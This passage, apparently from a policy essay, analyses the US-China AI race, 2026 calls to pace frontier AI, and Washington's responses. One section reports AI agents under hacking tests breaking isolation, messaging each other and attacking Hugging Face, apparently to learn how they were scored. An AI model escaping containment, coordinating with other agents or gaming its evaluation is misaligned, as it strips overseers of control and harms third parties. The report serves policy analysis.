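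One likely reason ChinaTalk's number is higher is that a few laboratories use a large share of America's compute, while China spreads its chips over a market with more than 1,100 language models. The estimates also date from different times. Rented chips cannot explain the difference, because counting them adds to the Chinese side and lowers the ratio. 80,000 Hours applies the figure of sixteen to the two countries, which blurs the distinction between countries and laboratories.

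According to 80,000 Hours, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China does. The ratio of computing power in use is much lower, mainly because China uses so many American chips. If those chips supplied two-thirds of China's computing power, losing them would leave China with a third of what it has now, and the ratio in use would triple.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a smaller figure for research, giving one leading American laboratory about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers, human or artificial, cannot do all their work in parallel. His numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. At 1.9 times the speed, the American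 laboratory could give up almost half of its research speed and still keep pace with its counterpart.

Parrack also asks what would happen if the United States matched China's research spending and used the rest of its chips to run AI. Suppose China has one unit of compute, America has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. America would have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times as much as China. If four American laboratories each matched the entire Chinese research effort, America would still have 14 times as much left. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could have many AI systems defending its networks for every Chinese system attacking them.

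This is a different kind of safety margin from a lead in months. It would reassure anyone who thinks what matters most about AI is how much of it a country can run, but not someone who thinks one slightly better model could disable a rival's weapons, since running nine times as many copies of the weaker model might not help.

### Two ways to slow down

In one of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, the government limits either the compute that laboratories can use to build better models or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead in this scenario but stay ahead. At the rate implied by IFP's estimate, how much it loses depends heavily on the size of the cut and on which compute ratio is right. The table assumes that China's compute stays the same.

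| Compute advantage | Lead without distillation | Same, if American laboratories halve their compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | about 10 months |
| 9 times | about 10 months | about 7 months |
| 3.5 times | about 6 months | under 3 months |

If distillation still gave back 6.5 months, a halving would leave about three months of lead in the first row and almost none in the second. A cut of three quarters would use up the lead even in the first row. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds for moderate limits, and is safest if the companies also keep distillers out. The third row probably understates the Americans' total advantage, because an advantage of 3.5 times would predict a lead of only six months before any distillation, less than the seven months Epoch AI measures.

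In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. If distillation and similar methods put Chinese laboratories six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would get new models to learn from about six months later. They would follow the public frontier as closely as before but fall further behind the real one, which includes unreleased models. The American lead would grow only so far, because a Chinese laboratory that trails the real frontier by seven months plus the extra six is already close to where it would be on its own. American companies would lose some sales, but ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese rivals.

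Of the scenarios, release delays would lose the least ground to China, but they would also do the least about self-accelerating AI. ChinaTalk acknowledges that they are not pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory. They would do little to address the worry that a model will escape control while it helps to build its successor.

Parrack adds that pacing might not slow progress at all. By the autumn of 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already set OpenAI back weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. This argument is plausible, but it rests on one company's experience, and slower research would not necessarily have prevented the setbacks. His point about theft is stronger, since time spent securing laboratories protects whatever lead remains.

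### The case that every month counts

David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, took the opposite view, saying the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." His estimate is close to Epoch AI's, so he and the supporters of pacing mostly agree on the current gap but disagree about what Chinese laboratories would do if the Americans slowed down.

Suppose American laboratories slowed to half their current speed and Chinese laboratories did not slow. A seven-month lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 14 months. If Chinese laboratories slowed to three quarters of their speed because they had less to copy, the lead would last 28 months. If they also slowed to half speed, the lead would stay at seven months. Sacks is right if Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, and ChinaTalk is right if much of it is copied from American laboratories.

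A Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but cannot overtake it. Unlike a skier, though, China can also make progress on its own. As Chinese laboratories caught up, they would have less to copy, so their progress would slow to whatever pace they could manage alone. That could still be faster than the American pace if the Americans had slowed down enough. *America First*, an essay on the same question, concludes more carefully that dependence on American models "doesn't imply" that China could take over if progress on those models slowed.

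Several writers reject the idea that China mainly copies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects that Americans have extended Anthropic's original accusation against three companies to the whole country. Graham Webster of Stanford writes in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that "there is real innovation going on" in Chinese models. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a reason to doubt that this changes the estimates much. Labs with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better methods faster.

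Some measurements suggest that China was catching up in 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, to be four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, and attributed the gains to Chinese expertise and models tuned for Chinese chips.

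The gaps given as percentages are weaker evidence than those given in months. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a test where a few points near the top can represent a long period of progress. The Next Web (2026) reports a similar gap, under three percentage points, from Stanford's AI Index. That figure appears to come from dividing a 39-point difference by ratings of about 1,500 on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so percentage differences on it mean little. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people prefer the better model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

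On a broader index, the top American model scored 65 and the top Chinese model 47 in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, although the index's method had recently changed. The gap depends on the test and the month, so neither side should rely on a single result.

Advocates of speed have a better argument than the benchmarks: an American slowdown would bring a definite loss, while the Chinese slowdown expected to follow is a forecast. Chinese companies are also preparing for a time when they cannot copy. In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but made it difficult to surpass the leader. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind because of the ban. If other companies follow, China will depend less on American progress,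 and current estimates of its dependence will be out of date. Blocking Chinese companies from distilling American models could hasten this by leaving them no choice.

The compute advantage is not permanent either. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China's leading chipmaker to still be behind in 2027 and 2028, the years it considers most likely for an intelligence explosion, but it notes that American enforcement of the chip controls has been mediocre. China might also pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. By Parrack's ratio, four equal Chinese laboratories working together would have slightly more compute than one leading American laboratory. However, Hindustan Times reports that each American technology giant has a larger stock of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, so a pooled Chinese project could still be short of chips.

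All of these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take it over, the American advantage in compute should matter more, as long as American laboratories are allowed to use it. A rule that limited only compute could keep part of that benefit, but a rule against automated research would eliminate it and leave Chinese laboratories free to automate their own research. Fast-following could then speed China up more than it does now, because Chinese companies have copied most heavily in agentic coding (writing and testing software over many steps), which is also the skill an AI needs to help build its successor. Researchers at Chinese laboratories doubt that copying would be enough, and suggest that recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have built.

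## How Washington answered the 2026 calls to slow down

Between June and September 2026, people at the leading American AI companies asked three times for a way to slow AI development, each time citing AI's growing role in AI research. Officials could accept the danger they described or answer that China would not wait, so the replies are a good test of whether the argument for racing China persuades people with the power to act on it.

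### The June essay and an order from the Commerce Department

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* on June 4. They presented humanity as the referent object (what needs protecting) and warned that people could lose control of systems able to build their own successors. They mainly wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" while institutions and alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) caught up, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. According to EM360Tech, they also wanted a company that stopped to be able to confirm that its rivals had stopped too.

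The essay did not propose that anyone stop yet, but heise online's *Skynet scenario* reported it as a call for a global slowdown. Some politicians later made the same mistake about other proposals.

The first critics attacked Anthropic itself. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, who complained that Anthropic warned of catastrophe and raced ahead anyway: "you want the government to save us from... you." Gary Marcus, a researcher and longtime critic of AI companies, thought Anthropic was promoting an option it never meant to use, with its stock market listing in mind. Both men were denying Anthropic the authority that a security claim needs, and a company has trouble claiming that authority when it sells the product it warns about. The political economist Andrew Hall was more sympathetic and thought the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed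 not long before.

The government's strongest action in June concerned a different danger. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because they judged its capabilities similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models.

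These orders come closer to exceptional measures than anything else Washington did in 2026. Officials halted a company's main products within days, with few published rules. But the stated concern was national security, and the order targeted foreign users. It did not address the danger Favaro and Clark described, because Anthropic could still use the suspended models in its own research.

### The July letter

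On July 28, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signers in Willison's count included Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories wrote that society might need to "buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their explanation that nobody was doing so because "each company—and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's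 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests the signatories may have been adapting to an administration that was already restricting models.

In the terms of securitization theory, the letter is mostly riskification, because the signatories named no enemy, declared no emergency, and wanted a capacity that governments might use later. Both they and supporters of the race believe that no country wants to slow down alone. Supporters of the race conclude that America must go faster, while the signatories concluded that governments need a way to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position similarly, since each could see a reason to slow down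 but none could risk doing it first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident earlier that month had made the danger easier to picture. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

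The attack is evidence about control but only weak evidence about speed, because agents can escape a badly sealed test whether or not they are helping to build their successors. It still helped the safety reading in a way that measurements could not, because almost everyone understands a break-in. There was also no Chinese culprit, since an American company's software had attacked another company.

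OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run until August 28. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of the company, according to Axios. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. So the best evidence that a company could lose control of its agents led to a senator's inquiry and a request for regulation, both part of normal politics.

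### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

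Amodei was also trying to protect the American lead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports that he urged Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation by Chinese companies. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. His proposal therefore had two referent objects, since he wanted to protect humanity from AI that nobody controls and the United States from China. These aims are compatible if, as supporters of pacing argue, a larger lead leaves more room to slow down. Anyone in Beijing who reads the whole proposal will also see that it would force China to slow down while America did so voluntarily.

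Four well-known replies followed within days. According to Qi, Reuters reported the replies of House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported Trump's, and ETV Bharat reported Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg's.

| Speaker | Reply | What he wanted to protect | What he offered instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | The only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president | American leadership, as he explained later | His own judgment |
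| Johnson | A moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China | The competitive edge | Companies regulating themselves |
| Bessent | Laboratories should answer for what they create, but America must stay ahead | The lead over China | Accountability, without details |
| Zuckerberg | An industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary | No national interest in particular | Each company delaying its own models, as Meta had done with Muse |

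Johnson argued against a moratorium, but Amodei had called for pacing, which would slow research without stopping it. The argument about China is stronger against a moratorium, because a country that stops research loses ground even to a much slower rival. Johnson gave no reason to think that embedded evaluators, the one step Anthropic had already accepted, would help China.

None of the four men spoke of national survival. A "competitive edge" is something a company or industry has, and losing it can hurt a country without destroying it. Aschenbrenner and the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project-like program had described much higher stakes. Bessent came closest to combining concerns about competitiveness and survival, and he continued to do so for the rest of the year.

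Qi also quotes Chinese experts who argue that both American camps aim to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that when it gets harder to stay ahead "you want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would itself slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them a decisive edge. Amodei's call for chip controls supports their argument, but the July letter doesn't, because its signatories wanted an international effort. None of Qi's experts mention the letter. Ma's prediction was also partly wrong, because OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August and did so again in September, though each time after its own agents had caused trouble.

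China's foreign ministry was more diplomatic. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI.

### The accord, the force and the dialogue

When Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he also promised not to put "brakes" on AI or "stifle" it. Yet within about ten days, his administration had produced three apparent responses to the calls for caution.

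On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the promises that the Associated Press listed include nothing like his other two steps, which concern pace.

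Gizmodo reported that on October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The choice may reflect Trump's trust in Clayton more than his view of AI. The Paris School would still pay attention to the appointment because it put an intelligence official in charge of AI without any speech about survival.

The third was an agreement with China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' nearly identical descriptions of it. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council announced the same two parts, but called the first a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim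 that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI".

Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and proposed "super intelligence" as the new name for the whole technology. In the accord and in the names of the force and the dialogue, the American term can therefore mean a customer service chatbot as easily as a system far beyond human ability, so its use is not in itself a security claim. An analyst who counted the phrase in official speeches, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted "threat" and "militarization", would see what looked like sudden alarm about superintelligence in late 2026 but was mostly a change of vocabulary.

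On November 10 Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences and would keep competing.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, at the Asia-Pacific summit both men were attending, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced the main result, an agreement that a human should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and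 that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In AsiaOne's account, he reported no progress on shared testing.

A ban on autonomous military decisions is worth having, but it has little to do with recursive self-improvement, which would begin in a company's data center. Bessent also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. On this view, safe relations with China require staying ahead of it, so no agreement weakens the argument for speed.

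The dispute over chips continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips through foreign data centers, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Their next meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

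### Congress in November

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese AI models on November 20 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the foreword, they compared the models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They named dependence on Chinese products as the threat to American networks and infrastructure.

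Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarizes the chairmen's 12 recommendations, which include banning Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also wanted an American alternative to match Chinese open-weight models on price and performance, which means competing harder for customers. A company can build a cheap, good-enough model for Airbnb's customer service, one of the uses they investigated, without AI that improves itself.

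The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had asked for a Manhattan Project-like program in 2024, delivered its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) two days earlier. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, who had defended the program in 2025, were now its chair and vice chair. The report has a chapter on China's "bid to control the AI stack". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the main proposals on AI. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit for designated uses such as critical infrastructure. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that their sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that America needed.

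Radio Free Asia's summary mentions no program to race to AGI. If the full list of 30 recommendations has none either, the commission's proposals became less dramatic in the same year that the evidence of acceleration became stronger. One possible explanation is the commission's finding that a large gap in computing power remained, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). If the commission thinks the controls are working, it has good reason to ask for more of them before it asks for a crash program.

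Meanwhile, Congress was adding chip restrictions to its annual defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes four bills that lawmakers wanted to draw on. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese companies use them remotely. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions, but the defense bill was not final on December 1.

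Although this looks like successful securitization, it might have happened anyway. Lau and colleagues attribute much of the momentum to a scandal at Nvidia. American officials suspected that a businesswoman close to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, worked for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the allegation a smear. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Licensing records released on November 19, a few days before his return, showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May. Lawmakers had plenty of reasons to tighten the rules that didn't depend on how fast AI was improving.

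In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to make companies disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which wants to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

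Trahan will probably have an easier time in January, because Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, describes automated AI research as a potential threat to the world that Congress must act on quickly. That is a macrosecuritizing claim, yet the proposed measure is modest, a joint committee of the House and Senate. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against even a special House panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.

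### What voters think

More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues take this as a mandate to address AI policy. It is a mandate to do something, but the poll doesn't show which policies voters want. Someone angry about a data center that raised her electricity bill would say yes, and so might someone who wants America to build more data centers to beat China. The question also combines AI and data centers, which voters may feel differently about.

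Polls are more informative when people have to choose between safety rules and speed. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to carry on NSCAI's work, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. About 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The gap is too wide for small changes in wording to reverse, and the Project had no obvious interest in the result, having argued for years that America must compete harder.

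Still, the result is less useful for judging pacing than it looks. People support data security for reasons unrelated to losing control of AI, and keeping some rules is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a training run for three months. The respondents also answered a year before most of the evidence of acceleration appeared. Most importantly, neither option mentioned China. Americans who prefer safety to speed in general might choose differently if told that China would use the time to catch up.

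An experiment could measure how much mentioning China changes people's views on slowing AI down. Researchers would ask two randomly chosen groups the same question about slowing down, but tell only one group that China is close behind. Any difference in their answers beyond chance would be the effect of mentioning China. A third group could instead read that companies may lose control of their systems, which would show which warning moves people more. With 500 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points. Detecting a difference of five points would take roughly 1,600 people per group.

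Neither Gallup's question nor the exit poll was such an experiment, so neither can show whether the race framing persuades voters. Most people would like AI to be both safe and American, so politicians who say the public wants America to win and activists who say it wants to slow down can each point to an answer most Americans would probably give.

### How far the race reading won

Trump and Johnson accepted the race reading as a reason to refuse limits on AI companies. Bessent accepted it too, although he thought it compatible with talks on safety. Refusing limits takes no vote, money or new power, and it leaves the companies doing what they were already doing. Securitization theory is concerned with exceptional measures, and the three men proposed none in these replies. By that standard they did not securitize acceleration, although they got most of what the race reading recommends. Supporters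 of the safety reading have a harder task because they need the government to do something new.

It is also uncertain how much the argument about China influenced Trump. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, well before most of the evidence of acceleration existed. He might have rejected Amodei's proposal regardless of China and mentioned American leadership because it was the most respectable reason available.

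Washington's severe measures, the June orders and the November chip rules, were mostly meant to keep American technology out of foreign hands. Officials treated China as a threat in several of them, but did not justify any of them by saying that AI had begun to improve itself. Leaders of both parties in Congress also supported chip restrictions that would slow China down without speeding up any American laboratory.

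The company leaders accepted only part of the argument that the United States is in a race with China. Amodei agreed that China limits how far the United States can slow down, and wanted chip controls to loosen that limit, but he did not agree that China was a reason to go faster. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in the same week. The race argument was therefore enough to block a binding slowdown in 2026, but not to win emergency support for more speed.

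## Who gains when AI progress is described as a race

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson could refuse to limit AI companies without spending anything. Other groups that describe AI as a race with China need something from the government, such as money, contracts or authority. Public budgets and contracts make it possible to compare what some of them asked for with what they received.

### What the armed forces asked for and what Congress granted

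The Pentagon's funding requests for AI more than doubled in three years, from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Transformer. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a program to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. Defense One (2026) reports that Replicator stalled under criticism from Congress and never had steady funding, and that in late 2025 the Pentagon moved it into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That office had $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office.

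Most of that money may never arrive. The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion in total and hoped to get $350 billion of it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures with a simple majority (DefenseScoop, 2026). Only $1 billion of the drone office's $54.6 billion was in the base budget, and the rest depended on the $350 billion package (Breaking Defense, 2026). House appropriators provided the $1 billion but called it "risky and uncoordinated" to pay for major purchases through a separate bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* appeared alongside news that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would keep pushing for the package whatever the result of the midterms. From January, he will need a Democratic House and Senate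 to pass it. If Congress settles on $1 billion, the office will have more than four times its old budget but less than 2 percent of what the administration wanted.

Fear of China is only one of the reasons for these requests. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea among America's adversaries, but it also cites low munitions stocks as a problem, which American operations in 2026 had exposed. The administration sought increases almost everywhere, including, according to Janes, 24 percent for the Army, 26 percent for the Navy and 34 percent for the Air Force. A larger drone fleet has little to do with which country automates AI research first.

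Another request is closer to the race that people in AI companies talk about. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centers and supercomputers. A Pentagon official said that it fits the White House's AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The armed forces would own the computers, which would give them some independence from the AI companies, and chipmakers would gain a very large customer.

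The armed forces also want looser rules. In May, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, whether its directive on autonomous weapons was keeping pace with the drone office. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes his reply that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could do and partly because of lessons from fighting Iran. At the same hearing, he said America led China in AI by six to 12 months. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote. The House's defense policy bill would speed up the approval of AI models for military use, although MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* notes that it would also set up a program for reporting AI incidents.

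The intelligence agencies' gains are harder to identify because most of their budgets are secret. Their clearest public gain is authority, since Trump chose the director of national intelligence to lead his Super Intelligence Force.

The Energy Department's laboratories have also gained a larger role. Trump's executive order of November 2025 launching the "Genesis Mission" told the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a single AI platform for research. The order described a race for technological dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which created the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. It provided no money, because only Congress can appropriate funds.

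### Contractors

The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang told the president in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, and had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, argued that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022.

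"Up to" describes the most that the government may spend under a contract, which can be much more than it ends up paying. Wang testified in July 2023, a year after Scale AI's deal, so his testimony cannot have won him that contract, although a list of warnings beside a list of contracts could suggest that it did. The testimony could have helped him win later contracts, and he may have made the same argument to officials in private before 2022.

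### Commissions, think tanks and the people they supply

The National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report warned that America was unprepared, asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had run one of those companies. The commission closed on October 1, 2021, as Congress had scheduled, and that month Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project with private money. The AI Now Institute points out that the two organizations shared the same stated goals and the same two leaders, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari. In effect, the temporary commission continued as a permanent organization that did not answer to Congress.

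Other institutions gained influence through the people they trained or employed. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where several of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls had worked. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. The China analyst Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes Washington think tanks as "uncritical supporters" of policies against China's AI industry. He traces the idea of using chips as a choke point partly to people who worried about AI alignment.

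The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has a simpler interest. Congress pays it to look for dangers in the relationship with China, and its members would have little to do if they reported none. Its warnings may still be true, but this interest is a reason to check them.

### AI companies and their investors

*When the chips are down*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim finished in April 2026, is the most direct study of how the technology industry uses the race. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that the idea of a race has taken hold. One of the four based a Transformer article on it. According to the article, they traced how the industry invoked China to get the policies it wanted on export controls, military partnerships and regulation. The article starts in 2017 and compares what executives said in testimony, advertisements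 and policy submissions with their companies' contracts, donations and links to officials.

This method is good for identifying who invoked China and who stood to benefit. It can't show how much difference the argument about China made, because that would require a comparison with companies that asked for similar things without mentioning China.

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and invoked it in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by the government, and looser copyright rules for training data. The copyright proposal is the most revealing, because free access to books and newspapers might help an American company keep up with China but would save that company money whether or not China was competing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Anthropic and Google also used the language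 of national security or global competition in their comments, although Google named no rival in the passage the paper quotes.

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation before anyone had measured an acceleration in AI research. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that antitrust bills in the House would endanger national security. Former senior defense officials made the same case in a letter, and *Politico* found that all 12 signers had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The AI Now Institute, which recounts these events, notes that China was then tightening antitrust rules for Alibaba and Tencent. President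 Biden rejected the lobbyists' argument in his 2021 order on competition, saying that the best answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The bills never became law, but the companies also had many other arguments against them.

The companies and their investors also spend money on elections. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), which has raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has set up two super PACs. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The fund raised $239 million, so each company supplied less than half a percent of it, and their donations were probably too small and too similar to have gained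 any of them much.

Government appointments may matter more than donations. According to Transformer, David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI before he became Trump's AI adviser. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, came from Scale AI. A company can more easily persuade the officials who can authorize a measure if some of them used to work in its industry.

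Some investors would gain even if Washington did nothing. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, which Transformer says manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly holds shares in energy, chips and data centers. It profits if companies keep building, and belief in the race is one of several reasons they might.

### Nvidia and its opponents

These groups want different things. The table shows what four kinds of company say about China and what they ask for.

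| Company | Argument about China | Policy it wants | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
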